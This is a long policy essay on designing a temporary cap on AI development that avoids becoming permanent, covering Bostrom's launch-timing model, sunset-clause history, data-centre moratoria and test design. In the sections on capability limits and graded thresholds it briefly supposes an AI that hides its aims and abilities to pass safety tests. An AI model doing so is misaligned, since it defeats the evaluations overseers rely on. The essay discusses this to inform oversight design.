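The formula separates caps that end from caps that don't, but most restrictions in other fields had no fixed date on which they became permanent. They stayed in force year after year. Suppose a cap has a 20% chance of being lifted each year, however long it has lasted. It then lasts five years on average, and the chance that it is still in force is about 11% after ten years (0.8¹⁰) and about 0.1% after thirty.

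Such a cap is almost certain to end, so the loss it causes comes from delay. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and the rate among those now alive will rise as they age, so we can suppose that each year of delay loses 1% of the benefits. Averaged over all possible delays, *d* is then about 0.95, as in the table. This cap would still have an 11% chance of lasting long enough to count towards Barnett's estimate of 10–50%, so that estimate can't serve as a value for *p*.

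The result is very different if the cap becomes entrenched. If the chance of lifting it is again 20% in the first year but falls by a quarter every year after that, to 15%, then about 11%, the cap has a 45% chance of still being in force after ten years and a 43% chance of never ending. At first, this cap would look similar to one with a constant 20% chance of being lifted each year. After three years, the chance of still being in force is 60% for the entrenched cap and 51% for the other. By the time anyone could tell which kind they had, the years when the entrenched cap was easiest to lift would have passed.

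### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom asks how long people should wait before launching superintelligence, considering only the interests of people now alive. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, because 170,000 people already die every day.

The simplest version is a choice between launching immediately and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if

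(1 − risk of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever the risk is below about 97%. The break-even formula gives the same answer if *p* is 1 and *b* is 40/1,400. But the threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, according to Bostrom's own table.

A more useful version allows for waiting. Each year, safety research reduces the risk by some fixed percentage, but some people die before they can benefit. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

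(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *s*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (2.5%, or one in 40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (one in 1,400), and *s* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, *s* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%. The table gives the resulting waits.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 95% |
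|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The original table has 14.3 years instead of 31.4. A reader who re-ran the model noticed the mistake, and the formula confirms it.)

Most of the waits are short, for two reasons. If research reduces the risk quickly, further waiting soon adds little. If research reduces it slowly, people die during the wait for little gain in safety. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts very high and research makes slow but useful progress.

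Long waits also become more common if people care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the best wait for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year is 29 years instead of zero, because the extra centuries of life count for much less while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. But if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best wait is zero again.

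Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the actual system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause is about 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. Letting the launch date depend on safety tests improves the outcome by up to 3.6% in eight scenarios, although Bostrom assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

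The practical advice is to move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to pause before using it widely. This supports a late cap over an early one, but not every cap near human level, because a rule against training the next system would also stop researchers from studying it.

### The death rate in the model is too high

The 2.5% death rate makes waiting look more harmful than it is. If 2.5% of the world's people died each year, there would be more than 500,000 deaths a day, not 170,000. The mistake comes from assuming that everyone is equally likely to die in any year, when most people now alive are fairly young and face a low risk for decades, followed by a much higher one.

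This matters most for short delays. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, a death rate of 1% raises the best wait under the same formula from 8 months to 8.6 years. Discounting and a better quality of life would change the figure again, but the case for rushing is weaker than it looks in the table.

### Adding the chance of permanence

Bostrom's calculations leave out the chance of a permanent ban because they assume the launch happens on the chosen date. Including that chance makes some of the recommended pauses look very fragile.

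If the starting risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the recommended wait of eight months raises life expectancy by less than a year, from 1,120 years to almost 1,121. Even a one in a thousand chance of the pause becoming permanent would make it do more harm than good. If the risk halves every year instead, the recommended wait is 2.6 years, and the pause does more good than harm only if its chance of becoming permanent is below 12%. With a starting risk of 50%, that threshold is 24% if the risk falls by 10% a year and 45% if it halves every year.

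A pause can therefore be worth a considerable chance of permanence if it removes a large danger, but almost no chance if it adds little safety. These figures use the 2.5% death rate and count only people now alive. A lower death rate would raise all of them.

### Whose interests count

That last restriction has attracted the most criticism. In a comment on Bostrom's post, Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end.

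In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström makes a similar objection and adds that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also suspects that Bostrom's disclaimers let him disown reckless conclusions that readers will still take seriously.

Bostrom replied that he considers this moral view a possible part of a better one, not the correct view itself, and that examining one part at a time is useful. Wanting one's children to live would favour waiting, but wanting one's parents to live would favour hurrying. The calculation can inform a decision but doesn't settle who should make it. He also denied that the 97% threshold shows what risk is "acceptable", because the simple model leaves out how gains and losses are distributed and gives a person's thousandth year the same value as their fiftieth.

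These are reasonable answers, but the results change a great deal if people care even a little about future generations. One reader re-ran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for everyone who comes later. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait increased from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy would still be 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

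*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) models humanity's survival instead. In it, waiting makes sense as long as a year of safety research improves the odds of survival by more than a year of other dangers worsens them. If those other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the best wait starting from the same 20% risk is about 29 years, and AGI would launch at a risk of just under 1%. Binder was surprised that a risk of a few per cent could so easily be a rational gamble even for humanity, and warned that people who value only their own survival should accept more risk.

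Among people now alive, the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse off would make the best launch date earlier.

### How long people would live, and what else might help them

Another objection is to the life expectancy of 1,400 years. Bostrom concedes that he chose the number "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when AI is quite dangerous. He adds that his later models don't always favour an immediate launch, even if people would live for a billion years, because they discount the future and give less weight to each additional year. That makes the exact lifespan less important, but it doesn't show that everyone would receive the treatment or want to live for centuries. If only the rich got the treatment, average life expectancy could be high even though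 most people had taken the risk for nothing.

Medicine might also improve without superhuman AI, which Bostrom agrees could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that the rate of ageing would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to postpone superintelligence by fifty years, since most would expect to live to see it. In the scenario with rapid early safety progress, if everyone had the death rate of a 20-year-old before the launch, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years when the risk starts at 50%, and from 6.3 to 18 years when it starts at 80%.

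Critics complained that Bostrom never estimated how likely such a breakthrough is, although its likelihood could change the conclusion. He replied that longevity research had been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as another reason to pause as late as possible. If human-level AI could cure most of the diseases people hope superintelligence will cure, fewer people would die while waiting, and a permanent cap would do much less harm.

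## Sunset clauses: how often they end anything

The usual safeguard against a temporary law becoming permanent is a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The American ban on funding embryo research lasts only one year at a time, but Congress has kept renewing it for three decades. Other temporary laws have ended on schedule, including at least one safety law that almost everyone in Congress who voted on it wanted to keep.

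### What happens if nobody acts

A law with a sunset clause expires unless legislators vote to renew it, so anyone who can block that vote can end the law. Without the clause, the law would stay in force until legislators repealed it, and blocking a vote could only preserve it.

Suppose five parties must all agree to repeal or renew a restriction, and each has an independent 80% chance of wanting to keep it. Without an end date, the restriction is repealed only if all five want to end it, a chance of about 1 in 3,000 (0.2⁵). A sunset clause makes it expire unless all five want to keep it, so its chance of surviving falls to 33% (0.8⁵). Real parties influence each other, so the true difference would be smaller, but it could still be large.

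A review clause is much weaker than a sunset clause, because the law stays in force if legislators do nothing by the review date, as the whaling moratorium has since its 1990 review date. An exit condition ends a law when a test is met rather than on a set date. Senator Sanders's data-centre bill of March 2026 has a loose exit condition, since the bill would halt construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI.

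Drafters can also combine these devices. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) describes a conditional sunset, under which a law expires unless an evaluation finds that it works. In one version, legislators must still vote to renew the law after a good evaluation. In the other, a good evaluation keeps the law in force automatically, so the evaluator effectively decides whether it continues.

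The renewal procedure can cancel the effect of a sunset clause. In Britain, ministers often extend temporary laws by order. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, explain that some orders need a vote in both Houses of Parliament, while others take effect unless one House objects. If an extension needs only the second kind of order, Parliament has to act to end the law, as it would with a permanent one.

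### The arithmetic of renewal

Suppose a law has a term of *T* years, and legislators renew it each time with probability *q*. The law is certain to last for its first term, has a chance *q* of a second, *q*² of a third, and so on. Its expected life is

*T*(1 + *q* + *q*² + …) = *T* ÷ (1 − *q*)

A two-year law that legislators renew 80% of the time lasts ten years on average. One in five such laws would end after two years, but about a third would still be in force after ten years and a tenth after twenty.

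| Term | Expected life if the chance of renewal is 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |

A shorter term won't make a law end sooner if legislators become enough more willing to renew it. A one-year law with a 90% chance of renewal lasts as long on average as a five-year law with a 50% chance. Legislators could realistically be more willing to renew a one-year law, because there is seldom much new evidence to discuss after a year. Congress has renewed the embryo rider about thirty times in a row. If the chance of renewal were 90% each time, a run that long would happen only about 4% of the time, so the true chance is probably higher.

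The formula also leaves out the possibility that legislators make the law permanent. Suppose that at each expiry there is a 70% chance that they renew it for another term, a 20% chance that they let it lapse and a 10% chance that they remove the end date. The chance that they eventually remove the end date is then 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or one in three, compared with one in ten at the first expiry alone.

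### What researchers have found

No study gives a value of *q* for laws in general, and the evidence from different countries seems to conflict. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance*, Bar-Siman-Tov describes research on temporary laws in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Temporary laws rose from 3.5% of new laws in the first Knesset to 15.4% in the nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws in the study had expired, although other scholars had commonly assumed that such laws rarely end.

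Molloy and colleagues are much gloomier about emergency laws. In a review for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that works with parliaments abroad, they find that legislators have usually renewed these laws beyond their original expiry date or made them permanent. They also cite an international study by John Finn, who concluded that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire.

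Both findings can be right. Many temporary laws deal with a temporary problem, such as the aftermath of an earthquake, so nobody has a reason to renew them. Terrorism doesn't end on a known date, and neither would the danger from superhuman AI. The Israeli result is good evidence that sunset clauses can work, but a cap on AI has more in common with the laws that Finn studied.

One reason legislators extend temporary laws so often may be that they barely look at them. Four members of the House of Lords spoke in the 2003 debate on renewing Britain's power to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Thirteen members of the House of Commons attended the first debate, in 2006, on renewing the law that replaced it. A Commons committee later spent 32 minutes considering whether to extend another set of restrictions on suspects for five years. Molloy and colleagues cite a 1990 survey in which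 twelve American states had given up regular sunset reviews of their government agencies, partly because the reviews took so much time and money and closed fewer agencies than people had hoped.

Molloy and colleagues argue that a sunset clause succeeds if it leads to a proper review, whatever legislators then decide. That is a sensible standard for most laws. But someone worried about a permanent cap would take little comfort from a thorough debate every few years if it always ended in renewal.

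Two studies looked at how sunset clauses affect a bill's chances of passing. In one, Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel took a random sample of 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007–2009. About 31% had a time limit, and 13% of those became law, compared with 5% of the permanent bills. The two groups differed in other ways, so Fagan and Bilgel also used a statistical model. They estimated that adding a sunset clause raised the probability of passage by about 60%, or by 20% if the bill already contained another one. Underhill and Ayres point out that this estimate doesn't show why the bills passed, and that the model assumes temporary laws are easier to enact.

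Underhill and Ayres tested the usual explanation, that opponents will accept a law more readily if it is going to expire. They recruited 1,639 American adults online and showed each one a proposed health law. The law was liberal, conservative or neutral. It had no end date, a five-year sunset clause, or a clause that ended it after five years unless the health department certified that the law had worked. Participants rated their support on a seven-point scale.

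Neither kind of clause raised support overall. Both raised support for the conservative laws, such as tougher penalties for drug possession, because liberals objected to them less. Conservatives did not become more supportive of the liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because only one side compromises.

The political difference may not replicate. Underhill and Ayres had not predicted it, they did not correct for running many statistical tests, and the sample had fewer conservatives than liberals. The participants were also members of the public, who don't bargain over bills as legislators do. A more useful result for drafters is that a sunset clause had no general effect on support. An end date might win a cap some votes in Congress, but it would be unwise to assume it will reassure the public.

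### Laws that lapsed and laws that stayed

The histories of individual laws are more informative about why some end.

| Law | First term | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US assault-weapons ban, 1994 | 10 years | Lapsed in September 2004 |
| US ban on taxing internet access, 1998 | 3 years | Renewed several times, permanent from 2016 |
| British Prevention of Terrorism Act, 1974 | 6 months | Renewed or re-enacted until a permanent law replaced it in 2001 |
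| British 28-day detention limit, 2006 | 1 year | Renewed until January 2011, then lapsed |
| Canadian powers of preventive arrest, 2001 | About 5 years | Lapsed in 2007, restored in 2013 |
| US power to demand business records, 2001 | 4 years | Renewed several times, lapsed in March 2020 |

The assault-weapons ban stopped the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic rifles and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. It passed the House of Representatives by two votes. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend it for another ten years, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun-makers from lawsuits. Gun-rights supporters then turned against the whole bill, which the Senate rejected 90 to 8. President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension, but the House leadership never held a vote on one. Opponents could end the ban by blocking an extension, without a majority for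 repeal. Its supporters have since needed the votes to pass a new ban. The House passed one in 2022, but the Senate did not take it up.

The internet law was also a moratorium, though on taxes rather than technology. In 1998 Congress barred states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years, supposedly to give people time to work out how to tax a young industry. Internet companies and their customers benefited, and few members of Congress wanted to vote for what looked like a tax increase. Congress made the moratorium permanent in 2016 as part of a customs enforcement bill, although the industry was no longer young.

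Parliament passed Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974, which killed 21 people. The Act let the police hold suspects for up to a week without charge and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. It was due to expire after six months, but successive governments renewed or re-enacted it for 25 years. Labour voted against renewal for much of the 1980s and early 1990s, but after winning power it passed the permanent Terrorism Act 2000. While Northern Irish groups were still setting off bombs, any minister who let the powers lapse would have risked being blamed for the next attack.

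But ministers did let one British power lapse. In 2006 Parliament raised the time that police could hold terrorism suspects without charge from 14 days to 28, subject to yearly renewal. The coalition government that took office in 2010 let the extension expire in January 2011, and the limit returned to 14 days. Police had not needed to hold anyone longer than that since 2007, and ministers had draft bills ready to restore the 28-day limit in an emergency.

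Canada's powers of preventive arrest lapsed in 2007 because the Conservative government, which wanted to renew them, had only a minority of seats. The opposition parties defeated the renewal motion by 159 votes to 124. Parliament restored the powers six years later, when the Conservatives had a majority.

Some temporary American surveillance powers have become permanent or been renewed repeatedly, but at least one has lapsed. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 of its sections an end date, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two let investigators obtain business records. It became much harder to renew after 2013, when the public learned that the government had used it to collect nearly everyone's telephone records. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. In 2020 the two chambers passed different extensions, President Trump threatened a veto, and the power lapsed.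 Congress renewed Section 702, a separate power to collect foreigners' messages from American companies, in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

In every case where a law lapsed, someone who could block renewal either wanted the law to end or did not much mind. This was the House leadership for the weapons ban, the opposition for Canada's arrest powers and a new government for Britain's 28-day limit. Laws survived when the people in charge of the vote feared blame for a lapse, or when everyone with influence liked them. Laws were also more likely to survive if they were attached to a bill that had to pass for other reasons, as the embryo rider is.

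A cap on AI would have some rich and well-organised opponents, which makes it more like the weapons ban than the embryo rider. But politicians would also fear being blamed for a catastrophe, as British ministers feared being blamed for a bomb. Whether the opposition or the fear mattered more would probably depend on how frightening AI seemed when the cap came up for renewal.

### Limits that a council cannot extend

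A legislature can always change an expiry date it has set, but local councils in some American states can't extend a building moratorium beyond the limit in state law.

A building moratorium lets a council refuse applications while it writes new rules. Bommarito (2026), in *Moratorium Nation*, surveys the law on these pauses in all fifty states:

- Utah limits the initial pause to six months.
- Washington allows six months, or a year if the council adopts a plan of work. A council there can renew the pause in six-month steps, but must hold a hearing and make new findings each time.
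- California allows 45 days, with extensions up to two years in total. The council must find a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and publish a progress report ten days before the pause expires.
- North Carolina forbids an extension unless the local government has taken all reasonable and feasible steps to deal with the problem.
- Pennsylvania and Virginia don't allow local moratoria at all.

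Courts also limit moratoria, though more loosely. In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the authorities around Lake Tahoe did not automatically owe landowners compensation for a 32-month building freeze, but the majority said that courts should be especially sceptical of moratoria longer than a year. Judges also look at whether officials spent the time working on new rules, so a council that did nothing during a pause has a weak defence if a developer sues. Bommarito found that more than a third of the moratoria he analysed stated no intention to study the problem.

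These limits are more reliable than an ordinary sunset clause because the people who want to extend the pause don't set the limit. Congress has no authority above it to impose such a limit. It could ban renewing a cap after ten years, but a later Congress could repeal the ban by ordinary majority vote.

A hard time limit on a pause also doesn't determine what replaces it. Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, adopted a 45-day moratorium on data centres in January 2026 and extended it in March to January 2027, according to *California Moratoria* (2026), one of Bommarito's lists of local pauses. In June 2026 voters approved a permanent ban, with 88% in favour. The council could have kept the moratorium for at most two years, but only another public vote can remove the ban.

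### The data-centre moratoria of 2025–26

Monterey Park is one of hundreds of American places that have recently stopped data-centre construction. Residents worry more about electricity bills, water and noise than about superhuman AI. But the pauses are an unusually large sample of temporary restrictions, all on the same industry and nearly all with an end date.

By April 2026 Bommarito had found 222 local moratoria. About 207 covered data centres, and most of the others covered cryptocurrency mining. Local governments had adopted 130 of the 222 in the first four months of the year. KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gave a much higher count in October, but that count included outright bans.

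It is too early to say what share of these pauses will end on time. The online dataset for *Moratorium Nation* lists 148 of the 222 as in force, 24 as pending and 50 as replaced, expired or rescinded, so about a quarter of those adopted had already ended by April. That is quite a high share, given that the median term was a year and most of the pauses were only a few months old. But the 50 include both pauses that expired and pauses that were replaced by permanent rules, some of which may be strict.

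A later count, *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026), is less encouraging. It used an AI model to classify records of local meetings between January and early September 2026, and found 270 places that had adopted a moratorium, 25 that had extended one, five that had repealed one and three that had let one expire. If those 33 extensions and endings were a fair sample, a moratorium would have about a 76% chance of being extended, and a one-year pause would last a little over four years on average.

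They are almost certainly not a fair sample. A council has to vote to extend a moratorium but can let it expire without discussion, so a search of meeting records will find most extensions and miss many expiries. Adhikari works for GatherGov, which sells these records to developers and benefits if developers see moratoria as a serious threat. The true chance of extension is probably lower than 76%, but nobody has published a figure that would establish it.

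A short pause can easily grow. DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted a 100-day moratorium in July 2025 and has extended it repeatedly, most recently to March 2027, which would bring it to about 20 months. Baltimore County added a year to its pause in September 2026 (Bansil, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*, 2026). In October, the commissioners of Spokane County, Washington, voted unanimously to move their deadline from December to June 2027 (KXLY, *Spokane County extends data center construction pause until June 2027*, 2026). Bulloch County, Georgia, extended its pause by six months on 1 December (Statesboro Herald, *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months*, 2026).

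Other places ended their pauses once they had written the new rules. Mason, in Michigan, lifted a 90-day moratorium after less than five weeks, when it created a zoning district for data centres. The moratorium was due to end on a fixed date or when permanent rules took effect, whichever came first. Social Circle, in Georgia, extended its 90-day pause once and then replaced it with permanent rules, according to *Georgia Moratoria*, another of Bommarito's lists. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, thinks many moratoria are transitional in this way, and tells developers that the rules that follow may matter more than the pause.

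Some places have turned a temporary pause on data centres into a permanent ban. Marshall County, Indiana, adopted a two-year moratorium in February 2025 and had made it permanent by August 2026, before the two years were up. It was then one of only three local governments with permanent bans on a list kept by the National League of Cities, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The list was incomplete and left out San Marcos, Texas, for example, which had banned data centres in June.

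Lawsuits have ended a few moratoria early. Hill County in Texas repealed its pause two weeks after adopting it, when a developer sued for $100 million. Texas counties generally have no power over zoning, so the county would probably have lost. The developer dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees.

States have been slower to act. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York imposed the first statewide pause, which stops certain environmental permits for data centres that would use more than 50 megawatts. Its first real test will come when it is due to end in the summer of 2027. Maine's legislature had earlier voted for a pause until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it because it made no exception for one popular project, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

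Local pauses are also much easier to tolerate than a cap on AI, because a company can build its data centre somewhere else. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the moratoria will probably delay only about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the areas they cover. A council that extends its pause therefore gives up some tax revenue and a few jobs, while the country gets nearly as many data centres as before. A national or international cap would prevent far more, so there would be more pressure to lift it and a greater loss if it stayed.

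### What sunset clauses cost

An expiry date makes it harder to plan. Congress has repeatedly let its tax credit for wind power lapse before renewing it, and wind farm construction fell by more than 70% in the year after each of the lapses of 1999, 2001 and 2003. Under a cap with an expiry date, AI companies would have to decide whether to spend billions on data centres for systems they might not be allowed to train. Some would build early to be ready, which would add to the computing power available when the cap ended.

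Each renewal also gives lobbyists another chance to change the law. Underhill and Ayres cite the legal scholar Rebecca Kysar, who argues that legislators can use the threat of expiry to extract concessions from groups that depend on a policy. This has sometimes worked in the public's favour, as with the fees that pay for drug reviews. But a company that could not defeat a cap might settle for an exemption at the first renewal and a bigger one at the second.

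If sunset clauses do help bills to pass, they help bad bills as well as good ones. Legislators may examine a law less closely when they expect to review it in a few years, and that review may last only half an hour. The end date can also be a pretence. Many of the American tax cuts of 2017 were due to expire after 2025, which reduced the projected ten-year cost of the cuts from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Critics said at the time that Congress would probably extend them, and in July 2025 it made most of the expiring cuts for individuals permanent.

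Finally, a law can lapse when hardly anybody wants it to. The US government inspected chemical plants for security against terrorists under a law that expired on 28 July 2023. Three days earlier, the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it. The Senate was about to leave for the summer and could pass the extension in time only if no senator objected, but Rand Paul objected. The inspectors lost their authority, though the chemicals were as dangerous as before. If a cap on AI lapsed like that, developers could legally start training more powerful systems at once, and renewing the cap a few months later might be too late.

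## Writing an AI cap that can be lifted

The American law on chemical plants lapsed while the plants were still dangerous, and the rider on embryo research is still in force after thirty years. Anyone drafting a cap on AI has to avoid both outcomes, and most choices that make one less likely make the other more likely.

### What to limit

A cap could limit how capable AI systems are, how much computing power companies use to train them, how fast they improve or what people use them for.

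A limit on capability would target the danger most directly. But a company can't be sure what a model can do until it has trained it, and a model that hides its aims might hide its abilities too. The regulator also needs a way to measure capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Better models have lower scores, and the scores of OpenAI's models have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026).

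Anthropic's chief scientist replied in December that perplexity is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). It measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan argues that perplexity therefore misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

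Good evidence supports the first of these objections. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though they came out almost three years apart. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. Ivanov doubts anyone can assume that this holds for the leading companies, but if it does, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

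Scores are also awkward to compare across companies. Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which makes each piece easier to predict and lowers the score. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that a rule that ignored this difference would make Anthropic look closer to the limit than it is. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct.

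Computing power is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. But computing power is a rough guide to capability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A limit of 10²⁶ would have allowed most of that year's Claude models.

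A cap on computing power also loosens as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a regulator would have to lower the cap by about 65% a year to hold capability constant. This is partly an advantage for anyone worried about permanence, because a cap on computing power weakens when officials do nothing, while a cap on capability does not.

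The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level. A limit on pace is hard to turn into a permanent ban because it ends on a set date, but a short delay may achieve little. Limits on use could stop companies from doing AI research with their newest models, or restrict how many copies of a system may run at once. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) lists several of these options. Limits on use are easy to lift because the system already exists, but for the same reason somebody could steal it or break the rules overnight.

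Newton also points out that nobody yet has the means to enforce such limits, and that strict ones could in effect ban superhuman AI. The most practical design probably uses more than one measure. Inspectors can use computing power and perplexity to choose which training runs to examine, then use tests of capability and safety to decide whether to allow the system.

### A date or a condition

Lawmakers can't know when safety research will finish, so a cap with a fixed end date might lift while superhuman AI is still unsafe. A cap with an exit condition would stay in place until the research is done, but it would become permanent if nobody could meet the condition. California's ban on new nuclear plants, for example, is still in force because its condition on nuclear waste hasn't been met.

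A better test helps, but every test makes some mistakes. Suppose regulators test the next generation of AI once a year, with either a lenient test or a strict one. The yearly chances in this comparison are invented.

| | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year of passing a safe system | 50% | 5% |
| Chance each year of passing an unsafe system | 2% | 0.1% |
| Cap still in place after ten years in which AI was safe | 0.1% | 60% |
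| Cap wrongly lifted during ten years in which AI was unsafe | 18% | 1% |

The lenient test almost never keeps a cap in place for long without reason, but it has nearly a one in five chance of allowing the release of something dangerous. The strict test is less likely to allow a dangerous release but more likely to keep the cap in place for long without reason. A ten-year end date with no test would lift the cap whether or not the AI was dangerous.

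Real tests could be worse than either. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. He would rather limit computing power, or delay companies' use of new models, than ban models above a certain level.

Drafters can combine a date and a condition, but they have to say how the two interact. If the cap ends at whichever comes first, it will end by the date even if AI is still dangerous. If it ends only after both have happened, it can last forever, because the condition may never be met.

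### Four remedies

One remedy is to make the terms short and limit the number of renewals. A cap with a three-year term and at most three two-year renewals would end within nine years unless legislators changed the law. That makes permanence much less likely, but the cap would end by year nine even if AI were still unsafe, with up to nine years of overhang. This design suits people who think the danger is fairly small and a permanent ban would be a disaster.

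A rising burden of proof lets the cap continue but makes each renewal harder. The first renewal might need 50% of the votes, the second 55% and the third 60%. But the danger doesn't fall just because time has passed. At the third renewal, 41% of legislators could end a cap that the other 59% had good reasons to keep.

Requiring more evidence for later renewals would be better than requiring more votes. The law could require recent test results showing that the next generation of systems is still unsafe. But if the cap stops everybody from building those systems, nobody can test them, and renewal will fail for lack of evidence. The law would therefore have to let somebody build them under tight security for testing.

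Carlsmith favours graded thresholds, which let regulators raise the cap one level at a time, with a separate test for each. If regulators make a mistake, they have allowed only a slightly stronger system. Pachocki also wants successive limits, each with a concrete milestone that developers must reach before going further. The scientists at Asilomar took a similar approach when they matched precautions to the risk of each experiment.

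Small risks add up, though. Ten steps that each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe carry almost 10% in total, so each step needs a stricter standard than the series as a whole. An AI that hides its aims might also pass every test that comes early enough to act on.

The fourth remedy is a deadline for the deciding body to define the test. The law could give it a year to publish the evidence it will accept and the pass mark. If the cap lapses when the body misses the deadline, the cap's opponents gain by obstructing the work, and if the cap stays, its supporters do. A fallback test written into the law would remove both incentives, although legislators would probably write a crude one. A body that meets the deadline could still publish a test that no system can pass.

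Graded thresholds help most, because they make both kinds of mistake smaller. A deadline with a fallback test is easy to add to them. A rising standard of evidence is useful if the law allows supervised research above the cap. A hard limit on renewals should be the last choice, because it prevents permanence at the risk of ending the cap at the wrong time.

### What happens if nobody acts

If legislators do nothing, a law with a sunset clause lapses, while one with a review clause stays in force. A cap with graded thresholds could instead rise by one level.

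A small rise in the cap is worse than renewal if AI is still unsafe and worse than repeal if AI is safe, but it is never the worst of the three options. A single stubborn senator could then raise the cap a little but not abolish it.

The drafter also has to decide what happens if the regulator does nothing. A regulator that never answers a safety case has in effect imposed a ban. The law can set a deadline for an answer, as Congress did for drug reviews. Treating silence as approval would be reckless for superhuman AI, so if the regulator misses the deadline, the case might go to a different panel instead.

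### Who decides, and who can block

Scher and colleagues would give power over their treaty to an Executive Council that starts with the United States and China and can expand. They want changes to require the agreement of only a few parties, so that the treaty stays flexible. That is sensible for a cap that might need to be tightened quickly, and it would also make the cap easier to lift. Smaller countries might reasonably object that two governments would be deciding for everyone.

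Under OpenAI's proposals, AI companies would agree on the limits among themselves, which raises the worry that they would be judging their own work. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Constantin reports that OpenAI also says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but society isn't an institution that can hold a vote.

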